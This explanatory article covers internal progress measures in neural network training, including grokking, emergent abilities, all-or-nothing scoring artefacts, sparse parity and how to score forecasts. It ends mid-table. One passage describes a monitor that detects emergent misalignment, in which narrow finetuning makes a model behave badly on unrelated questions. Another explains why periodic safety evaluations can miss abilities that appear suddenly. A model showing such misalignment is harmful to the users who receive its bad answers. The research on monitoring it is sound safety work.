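# Internal progress measures that change before a neural network's behaviour does

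## What is a progress measure, and what could it tell us?

A progress measure is a number, computed from a neural network's internals during training, that changes gradually while the network's performance barely changes. Such measures are of interest because researchers have repeatedly seen networks show no sign of an ability for most of training and then acquire it quickly. If something inside the network was changing all along, measuring that change might help explain the sudden gain or even predict it. Researchers have found good candidates in several small networks. It is harder to tell whether any of them would give useful warning in a large network.

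### Training, in brief

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). These start out random, and nobody sets them by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that developers specify only the learning procedure and then have to discover what the trained network can do.

At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made that error slightly smaller. This error is called the loss. It falls whenever the network puts more probability on the right answer, even if its top guess is still wrong. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a cruder measure. Engineers compute both on the training examples and on held-out data (also called test or validation data),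 which the network never trains on. A network that does well on the training examples but badly on held-out data has memorised the examples without learning the rule behind them.

Weights stay fixed between training steps, but activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input, differ from input to input. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head's attention pattern is the set of positions it draws on and how strongly it draws on each.

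A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Pythia, a public family of language models, has 154 checkpoints per training run: one from before the first step, one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Checkpoints let researchers measure things after a run has ended that nobody thought to measure at the time.

### A long plateau, then a jump

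In the best-known example of a late gain, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022, *Grokking*) trained a small transformer to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One table held division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint of its size, and trained on half of the table. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and its accuracy took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team discovered the effect when they accidentally trained a small network far beyond the usual stopping point.

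Power and colleagues used the term "grokking" for when a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples perfectly. The ordinary curves were misleading during this delay. Loss on the held-out half of the examples rose from around step 100 until around step 100,000, which an engineer would normally take as a reason to stop training.

Power and colleagues deliberately made that run extreme by giving it ten times their usual training budget and leaving out weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero and that made generalisation much easier in their other experiments. The rise in accuracy also looks more abrupt when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, because the climb to near-perfect accuracy lasted longer than the flat stretch before it. Accuracy rose more steeply in the one-layer transformer that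 Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model fitted its training data early, but its accuracy on other examples stayed low for around 10,000 passes through that data before rising to nearly 100%.

A behavioural jump is a rise in measured performance that is short compared with the plateau before it, where loss or accuracy stays flat. Many researchers prefer to call it a "phase transition", a term from physics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, cautions that the term is only qualitative unless its user specifies a scaling limit and an order parameter, which in physics is the quantity whose change defines the transition.

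### Two definitions

The phrase "progress measure" has two founding definitions, with different requirements. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies how networks learn which few bits of a random string determine its label. It defines progress measures as scalar functions of the training algorithm's state that predict the time to success. If w_t is the network's weights after step t, and T is the step at which the network first meets some fixed standard of success, then a progress measure is a function m whose value m(w_t) carries information about T − t, the number of steps left.

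A progress measure in this sense can exist only if training accumulates something before the network finds its solution. Suppose instead that the network guessed blindly, with the same small chance p of success at every step. The expected wait would be 1/p steps at the start and still 1/p steps after a million failures, and no function of the weights could improve on that estimate.

Nanda and colleagues adopted the idea and defined it more strictly. They require metrics that precede the jump, are causally linked to it, and vary more smoothly than it does. Smooth metrics are easy to find, and one example is the overall loss of language models, which falls smoothly as the models get larger, even where scores on particular tasks leap. But Nanda and colleagues point out that this smooth fall does not explain why the leaps happen.

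A causal link to an ability is also not enough to make something an early sign of it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the last Pythia checkpoint before an ability appeared and transplanted into it the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked. But they had formed in the same interval as the ability, and just as abruptly. They are therefore a good explanation of the jump but not an advance sign of it, at least with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

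Barak's definition would include a quantity that changes in step with learning but contributes nothing to it. Whether the quantity contributes matters once conditions change. A kitchen timer predicts when water will boil only if the stove is always on the same setting, while a thermometer in the pot still works after someone turns the heat down. Both definitions describe a progress measure as a number computed during training that changes more smoothly than performance and carries information about when performance will jump, which is enough for most purposes.

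A precursor is an internal event that happens before the behavioural jump, such as an attention head taking on a new role. A progress measure is a quantity rather than an event, but the moment it crosses a chosen threshold can serve as a precursor.

*From Approximation to Emergence* lists several possible progress measures: the size of the weights, the effective number of dimensions in a network's representations, and how well its features line up with known structure in the task. It advises looking for continuous measures like these before concluding from flat accuracy that learning has stopped.

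### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

Researchers can use a progress measure to explain a jump in a network's behaviour after it happens, detect it as it happens, or forecast it. They tend to conflate these uses, but each requires different evidence, even if the mathematics is the same.

Explanation is the easiest use of a progress measure, because the researcher has the finished network and the whole record of its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that researchers usually work out the completed mechanism at the end of training, derive a measure from it, and then evaluate that measure on the checkpoints saved along the way. It adds that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding behavioural ones are retrospective in this way. Such a result can be sound as an explanation,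 but it is weak evidence that the measure could be used for forecasting, because the researcher chose it already knowing what the network would learn and when.

Detection needs a rule that works while a run is in progress. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes one for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The monitor reads the model's activations every 10 training steps and estimates the share of its answers that are misaligned. On datasets that weren't used to calibrate it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the point where behaviour became dangerous. That count includes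 any runs where the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change, which is successful detection but not a forecast.

To score a forecast one needs a few more terms, and Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets them out with unusual care. The event is the first moment at which performance crosses a fixed standard. The standard must not be a fraction of the run's own best score, which nobody knows until the run is over. The forecasting rule may use only the record up to the present, and it may raise one alarm. Its lead time is the number of training steps between that alarm and the behavioural jump:

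lead time = t_event − t_alarm

Lead time alone is not enough to judge a signal, because a rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run would have a long lead time but be useless. Signals therefore also need to be tested on negative runs, which are training runs in which the ability never appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs in which the signal raises an alarm.

Negative runs differ in what they can test. Some would have gained the ability with a larger training budget, so an alarm on one of those is arguably correct. Others have settled into the wrong internal structure and may look like runs that are on their way to succeeding. Howe also creates negative runs deliberately, for example by removing from the training data the repetition that the ability depends on. The number of negative runs matters too, because a signal that raises a false alarm on a quarter of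 all negative runs still has about a 6% chance of raising none in a sample of ten.

A hypothetical example illustrates another pitfall. Suppose the same jump occurs at different times in four runs, and two signals each give a warning in every run.

| Run | Jump at step | Signal A alarms | Lead of A | Signal B alarms | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,980 | 20 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 4,980 | 20 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
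| 3 | 6,000 | 5,980 | 20 | 4,900 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 6,980 | 20 | 5,600 | 1,400 |

Both signals put the runs in the right order, from earliest jump to latest, so Spearman's rank correlation, the usual statistic for this, is 1 for each. But if the engineers take a reading every 100 steps, signal A's alarm and the jump first appear in the same reading. A signal that lagged every jump by 50 steps would also score 1. Rank correlation measures whether a signal tracks the differences between runs, not whether it comes before the jump.

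Howe compared two alarms across 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance choices). One alarm was based on training loss, and the other on an attention head that copies information from each token to the next. Both ranked the runs with a correlation of 0.977, but the median lead was 50 steps for the loss alarm and 975 for the attention-head alarm. Howe had registered rank correlation in advance as the only measure for comparing them, and concluded that this was a mistake.

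### Jumps between models

Progress measures track changes over time within a single training run. Much of the public discussion of sudden abilities instead compares separate networks at the end of training, which differ in size or in the amount of computation used to train them. CSET's explainer, for example, discusses abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, such as three-digit addition.

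The two are still connected. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks networks of the same size fall into two groups, those that succeed and those that fail, depending on the random seed. The proportion in each group changes gradually as size increases. A researcher who trains only one network per size sees a failure at one size and a success at the next, which looks like a threshold.

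Baherwani and colleagues tracked this variation between runs over the course of training, using ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in the larger models. All ten runs acquired it at each of the two largest sizes, while some of the small models never did. Part of the jump between sizes is therefore a jump within training that more often happens before the run ends in larger models. Even so, a measure validated on one kind of jump needs separate testing on the other. For example, a measure that gives 1,000 steps' notice of a change within a run may not predict what a model ten times larger will do.

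### Why testing behaviour leaves a gap

Progress measures matter to people concerned with dangerous abilities because of how developers test their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of leading AI companies and finds that they rely on evaluations to assess whether a model is approaching a threshold, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These evaluations happen at intervals. One framework document posted by METR (2025) provides for lighter and fuller rounds of testing at set trigger points during development and deployment.

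Periodic tests work well for abilities that grow slowly, because a rising score shows up in several tests before it becomes alarming, but they work badly for abilities that appear suddenly. If an ability takes 500 steps to appear and the tests come every 10,000 steps, there is only a 5% chance that a test falls while the ability is developing. Otherwise, the ability is absent at one test and complete at the next, by which time the model may have had it for thousands of steps. In the Pythia runs, for example, the probability of the right answer stayed very small until one checkpoint and had jumped by the next. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing the behaviour of intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the final model when a little more training can bring a new ability.

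An internal measure could in principle distinguish between two checkpoints that both score zero when one is much closer to the jump in score than the other. To be useful, the measure would have to change before the jump by more than the interval between readings plus the time someone needs to act.

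## Is the jump in the model, or only in how it is scored?

Some plateaus and jumps come from how researchers score a network's outputs. In those cases, the network itself may not have changed suddenly. Researchers first debated how common this is when comparing models of different sizes, but most of the arguments apply equally to checkpoints from a single training run.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until the models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest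 GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, but PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in architecture.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They did not think each ability had a fixed threshold. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Fine-tuning (extra training on the task itself) can also bring out an ability in a smaller model.

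### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps are products of the scoring rule. A language model's average loss per token usually falls smoothly as models get larger, so the probability p of getting a single token right should rise smoothly too. But arithmetic tests often give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L digits, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, then

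exact-match accuracy = p^L

while the expected number of wrong digits is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-digit answer, the two scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right (p) | Expected wrong digits | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
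| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the model gets two more digits right in the average answer, but its accuracy only reaches about 3%. Accuracy then climbs to about 60% as p goes to 0.95. Small test sets make the plateau look even flatter, because at p = 0.5 a model has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

The formula is an approximation because errors are not independent. If a model's errors all fell in the same answers, so that each answer was either perfect or wrong in every digit, exact-match accuracy would equal p and the scoring rule would create no jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that real models followed the predicted pattern quite well. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but when they scored the same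 outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier hand count found there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point or none. The researchers also deliberately produced an "emergent" ability in small image-compressing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

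Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, they found that its loss had been improving at model sizes where its accuracy was still near chance. They did not think this explained away the jumps, partly because scores that give partial credit also jumped. But Schaeffer and colleagues weakened that argument by showing in simulations that two common partial-credit scores, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, also respond sharply to small changes in the error rate. A better reason to doubt that scoring alone explains the jumps is that on three of the six tasks, the loss curve bent at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but say they have not shown that language models cannot have such abilities.

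### What a smoother score can do

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive, and a ten-step cyberattack may fail if any step fails. In such cases the jump in what a model can accomplish is real even if p rose steadily, though the smoother score makes the jump somewhat less surprising.

A smoother score can therefore serve as a progress measure. An engineer who sees per-digit accuracy rise from 0.5 to 0.7 knows that exact-match accuracy will rise sharply if the trend continues, and can estimate when. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the network's internals, but does need to know which task to score and to have a smoother score that tracks the ability.

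The second condition can be hard to meet on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve such benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer rose reliably with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the available options to sum to one, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, because the score now also depended on the wrong options. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer doubles from 1% to 2%, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.5% to 3%. The log-probability of the right answer has improved, but the model now picks the wrong option where it used to pick the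 right one.

A continuous score can also improve without the model learning anything about the answers. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the model's overall training loss had fallen to about 2.2, regardless of the model's size.

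When Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, the probability of the right answer was also flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, improved earlier. But a model that puts 25% on each of four options gets a Brier score of 0.75 without knowing anything, and the models did no better than that before the threshold. A model that guesses confidently and badly can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. This may account for some of the smooth curves in the 2023 mirage paper, which used the Brier score to argue that LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps were artefacts.

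Du and colleagues found a threshold at a loss of 2.2, but scores climbed gradually once the loss was below it. The threshold is also of limited use for forecasting, because its value applies only to their training text and tokenizer, and they could identify it only after some models had crossed it.

Averaging scores across questions can also produce a misleading plateau. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest first improved, then got worse, and then improved again. Before the jump, these opposite trends can largely cancel out, so the average looks flat.

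### One run per size

Zhao and colleagues found a split between successful and failing runs of the same size, which fits neither side of this debate. They looked for this split on four tasks by training many networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Task | Runs per setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Counting: train on sequences of up to 30 numbers, test on 60 | 250 | Separate successful and failing groups at many sizes; no failing group at the largest |
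| Addition: train on numbers of up to 35 digits, test on 40 | 200 | Separate successful and failing groups at many sizes |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, using pretrained Qwen2.5 models with the last layers reset | 80 (the appendix gives 20 for the larger model) | With 10% exam questions in the training data, the smaller model scored either near 0% or at least 25% |
| Turning English statements into questions | 80 | Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0% |

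On the exam, guessing among four options already gives 25%, so the main difference between the two groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. The grammar task is a cleaner example. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a network has to move the main verb's "does" to the front. A network that has learned to move the first auxiliary will move "doesn't" instead. Both rules fit the question examples in the training data, and the six-layer networks mostly settled on one or the other.

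The groups remained under smoother scoring. For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two clusters. On the exam questions, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the distribution of overall training loss across 80 runs had one smooth peak, so the groups did not simply reflect how well each run had trained overall.

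On the addition task, the share of successful runs grew gradually with network size, while the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. There was also a real threshold well before that switch, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs first appeared quite suddenly. This would have been easy to miss with only one run at each size.

A single run at each size can be badly misleading about when an ability appears. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes, and a developer trains one network at each. The chances that the first success comes at each size, from smallest to largest, are 10%, 27%, 38% and 23%, with a 3% chance of no success at all. Four developers could therefore report their results accurately and still give four different thresholds for the same ability.

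Single runs can suggest a trend in the wrong direction. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of network widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept getting better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs to estimate both the probability that a run will acquire the ability and how well it will perform if it does.

Training hundreds of copies is affordable only for small networks. The developer of a very large model usually has one run, and could not tell from even an accurate success rate whether that run will succeed. An internal measure could be especially valuable here if the runs that will succeed already differ internally from those that will fail. Zhao and colleagues compared finished networks, so their results do not show whether or when such a difference appears during training.

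### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

The mirage argument starts from a smooth average loss, but the average can be smooth even if a network acquires many skills abruptly, because small drops at different times can add up to what looks like a steady decline. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such drops in a small transformer learning three-digit addition. They split each change in loss by example and by the direction in which the weights had moved, then grouped examples whose losses had changed together.

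In the purest group, 97% of the examples were sums that required carrying a digit, compared with 51% when examples were grouped by their ordinary loss curves. More than a third of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. A larger model trained on Wikipedia showed similar hidden breakthroughs for particular grammatical constructions. The method uses checkpoints from the whole training run to choose its directions, so it can reveal past breakthroughs but not forecast new ones.

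Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The clearest candidates for real changes are jumps in which the loss itself is flat and then falls. Baherwani and colleagues produced a simple example by training a one-layer transformer to convert one string of 16 bits into another. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even, and the network had to learn which three. Its loss had long plateaus between sharp drops.

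When the researchers separated the loss by output bit, the drops corresponded to the network learning individual bits. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant inputs. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right positions from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The plateaus therefore came from the difficulty of finding the right inputs, not from the scoring.

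Their evidence from the Pythia language models is less decisive on this point because they plotted the probability of the right token rather than its logarithm. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand halves the loss on that token but is invisible on such a graph. Billa did find early changes of this kind, with log-probability moving 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy.

Grokking is harder to explain as a scoring effect. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, the loss on held-out examples, which is the usual smooth score, got worse for most of the plateau and did not indicate that the network would eventually generalise. If the network was making useful progress during that time, researchers have to look for it in the weights and activations.

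## How can a network make progress while its loss stands still?

Researchers understand hidden progress best in sparse parity, the task of finding which few bits of a long random string decide whether the label is odd or even. The task has only one right answer, and a network that relies on an almost-right set of bits scores no better than chance. The task is also simple enough that researchers can calculate how the weights change during the plateau. Barak and colleagues chose it for the study in which they defined progress measures.

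### No credit for a nearly right answer

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) explain the task with a light bulb and n switches. Only k of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those always switches the bulb between on and off. A learner sees the state of the bulb for many random settings of the switches and has to work out which k switches matter.

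In the mathematical version, each switch is a random bit x_i that equals +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If the relevant bits are the first three, then

y = x₁x₂x₃

which is −1 when an odd number of those bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The (n, k) sparse parity problem is to find the relevant set from examples.

Suppose a learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4, so that two of its three choices are right. Its predictions are x₁x₂x₄. To see how often they match the label, multiply the two together:

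(x₁x₂x₃)(x₁x₂x₄) = x₃x₄

Bits 1 and 2 drop out because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. What remains is +1 or −1 equally often, so the guess is right on exactly 50% of inputs. A guess with no correct bits would do equally well. The same cancellation happens for any two different sets, so distinct parities are uncorrelated. A learner that tries out sets and looks at their accuracy therefore cannot tell when it is getting closer to the right one. Dong (2026) later based a rate law for new abilities on this lack of partial credit in *The Kinetics of Training*.

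The examples contain plenty of information to identify the bits that matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples nearly always leave only the right one. The difficulty is computational, because the learner has to find that set without checking thousands of candidates one by one.

### A lower bound, and what it applies to

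For one large class of algorithms, there is a proof that no great shortcut exists. A statistical-query algorithm never uses individual examples. It works only with averages over the data, and each average may be off by up to some tolerance τ. Gradient descent with imprecise gradients falls into this class, because a gradient is an average over examples. If such an algorithm solves sparse parity with T queries, then

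T/τ² ≥ c · n^k

for some constant c.

The proof uses the fact that parities are uncorrelated with one another. If a query's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with it larger than τ. The query can return the same answer for all the others. One query can therefore single out at most about 1/τ² candidates, while the number of candidates grows as n^k.

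Algorithms outside this class can do much better. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, treats each example as an equation and finds the relevant bits from about n examples in about n³ operations, but only if the labels contain no errors. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49% of the labels in the training data and their networks still learned the right bits, so the networks were not carrying out Gaussian elimination.

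The bound also does not set a minimum number of training steps, because a network can succeed in very few steps if its batches are large enough. Edelman and colleagues rewrite the bound as a trade-off between the number of weights, the number of steps, the amount of data behind each gradient, and the lowest acceptable chance of success.

### Do networks search blindly?

Barak and colleagues tested 15 architecture settings. Six were ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and one of two activation functions (the function a neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs). Eight used zigzag, wave-shaped or other unusual activation functions that let a single neuron represent a parity. The last, a PolyNet, multiplied k weighted sums together. They trained each network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant bits, using batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples,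 three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions.

For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. With large enough batches, nearly all runs did. Transformers also learned the task, though less reliably. Every step used fresh examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. Even so, in most settings the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

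Training could produce such a curve by wandering at random until it hits the answer, in which case there would be no progress to measure. A random search through settings of the weights would take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, however few bits matter. In the experiments, the number of steps instead grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k. This doesn't rule out every kind of random search, because blindly trying sets of k bits would also take about n^k tries.

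The distribution of finishing times is better evidence against a blind search. A blind search has the same chance of success at every step, so about 67,000 out of a million runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of one small problem and saw no successes near the start, although some runs took far longer than the median.

They also repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples. These runs took similar amounts of time to finish, whereas runs from different starting weights took quite different times. The starting weights therefore largely determined how long a run would take, which is hard to reconcile with a search that depends on luck during training.

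A third test used wider networks. If each neuron searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues tried widths of up to 3 million and found that, beyond a certain point, extra neurons made almost no difference to the time needed. Edelman and colleagues found an exception when they connected each neuron to only a few randomly chosen inputs at the start. Some neurons in a wide network happened to begin with a favourable selection, which let the network learn from fewer examples. This advantage came from luck in the starting weights, and the result doesn't suggest that the network then searches at random during training.

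The power law broke down on longer strings, where the number of steps grew faster than the results on smaller problems had suggested. Blind search over sets would not behave like this. The finding that the networks learn at near-optimal speed therefore applies only to small problems, at least when the learning rate stays fixed.

### How the gradient picks out the right bits

Gradient descent has a signal to follow even without partial credit. At the start of training, a neuron computes a crude function that correlates very slightly with a great many parities at once, rather than the parity of one guessed set. These slight correlations are enough to separate relevant bits from irrelevant ones.

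Barak and colleagues show this with a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. The loss is −y times the output, so training rewards outputs that agree with the label. The population gradient is the gradient averaged over every possible input, or what an infinitely large batch would give. For the weight on bit i, it is

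gradient on w_i = −average of (y · x_i · M)

where M is 1 if most of the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise.

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y · x_i and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, y · x_i is a product of k + 1 bits. So the gradient on a weight measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with a parity of k − 1 bits if the weight is relevant, or k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant.

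The correlation between a function and a parity is called a Fourier coefficient, and its order is the number of bits in the parity. A majority vote has larger coefficients at low orders, because a single bit always pushes the vote in its own direction, while the product of many bits is only weakly related to which side has more votes. Barak and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at the relevant set if every coefficient of order k − 1 inside that set is larger in absolute value, by at least γ, than every coefficient of order k + 1 containing the set.

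For 51 bits of which four matter, their formulas give a gradient magnitude of about 0.00115 on each relevant weight, about 16 times the 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. Anyone who knew the population gradient exactly could tell which bits matter before training began, even though this neuron could never represent the parity by itself.

In practice the gradient is averaged over a limited number of examples, each contributing −1, 0 or +1, so with m examples it has a random error of about 0.7/√m. Reducing that error even to the size of the gap takes about 430,000 examples. In general, the gap for a majority vote shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1). The gradient contains the information from the start, but the signal is weak, as the lower bound requires.

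No single batch of 32 examples can reveal so small a difference. But the pull on a relevant weight keeps roughly the same direction from step to step, while the random errors partly cancel. Suppose the steady pull in each step is a hundredth of the size of the random error:

| Steps | Movement from the steady pull | Typical movement from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
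| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The steady part of the change in a relevant weight grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The relevant weights therefore look like all the others for a long time before they stand out. In the runs that Barak and colleagues plotted, the loss began to improve only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

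This account treats the gradient as fixed, but the gradient changes as the weights move. To check whether the gap survives, Barak and colleagues computed the gap exactly during training, using every possible input, for a single neuron with a wave-shaped activation function. In ten runs, the gap was there at the start and tended to grow, which their theory does not explain. They also suspect that the drift of the weights can hinder learning, which would explain why longer strings take more steps than expected.

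### Measuring the movement

The mechanism suggests a simple progress measure, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|

The measure ρ subtracts each weight's starting value because the weights begin at random sizes, which would otherwise hide small early changes. It uses the largest movement because only a few weights should have a strong steady pull, and an average over all the weights would dilute it. An engineer can compute ρ without knowing which bits are relevant.

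Barak and colleagues plotted ρ alongside the loss for several networks. ρ rose through the plateau, while loss and accuracy showed no change. When they trained on labels unrelated to the inputs, ρ followed a visibly different course. This is a simple kind of negative run, since there was no ability to acquire, and it shows that ρ was measuring more than the ordinary movement of weights during training.

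They did not analyse how ρ grows or test how accurately it predicts the step at which a particular run will jump. Their definition of a progress measure also allows trivial ones, so they offer ρ only as further evidence against blind search and rely on the mathematics to support the Fourier gap.

A later experiment shows that little of this progress reaches a network's outputs before its accuracy jumps. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, trained a very wide network on 100-bit inputs in which only six bits mattered. Its accuracy rose between about step 9.7 million and step 10.8 million. They then used checkpoints of this network to teach a much smaller one. The smaller network learned from one checkpoint's labels for a million steps, then from the finished network.

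The small network reached 100% accuracy when it learned from a checkpoint in the middle of the jump, but not from one at the beginning or the end. During the jump, the teacher's outputs correlated with each of the six relevant bits, which revealed which bits mattered. A perfect solution has no such correlation, because the true label is uncorrelated with any single bit, so the small network learned less from the finished teacher than from the half-finished one. At the beginning of the jump, after more than 9 million steps, the outputs still gave the small network too little to learn from. However, Panigrahi and colleagues made the teacher's outputs almost all-or-nothing, which may have removed weaker signals.

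### A case that can be solved by hand

Barak and colleagues also analyse the disjoint-PolyNet, a network whose weight growth can be calculated exactly. It divides the input into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The loss is again −y times the output.

In this network, the population gradient on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero. The gradient on the relevant weight in each block is equal in size to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If training follows the population gradient in infinitely small steps, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others.

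Take k = 3 and let every weight start at 1. The three relevant weights then always equal one another, so each one, w, obeys

dw/dt = w · w = w²

and the solution that starts at 1 is

w = 1/(1 − t)

The weight grows slowly at first, then faster and faster, and becomes infinite at t = 1.

To find the error, suppose each block has 10,000 bits. Within a block, the relevant bit contributes w or −w to the sum, and the 9,999 irrelevant bits contribute a random total that is typically around 100 in size. The sum has the same sign as the relevant bit unless the random total outweighs it. Let a be the probability that the random total is smaller than w, so that the relevant bit decides the sign. Otherwise the sign is right half the time. The network's answer is the product of three such signs, so its error rate is

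error = ½ − ½a³

While w is small, a is about 0.008w. The cube makes the effect on accuracy tiny, because a single block with a random sign makes the whole answer random.

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
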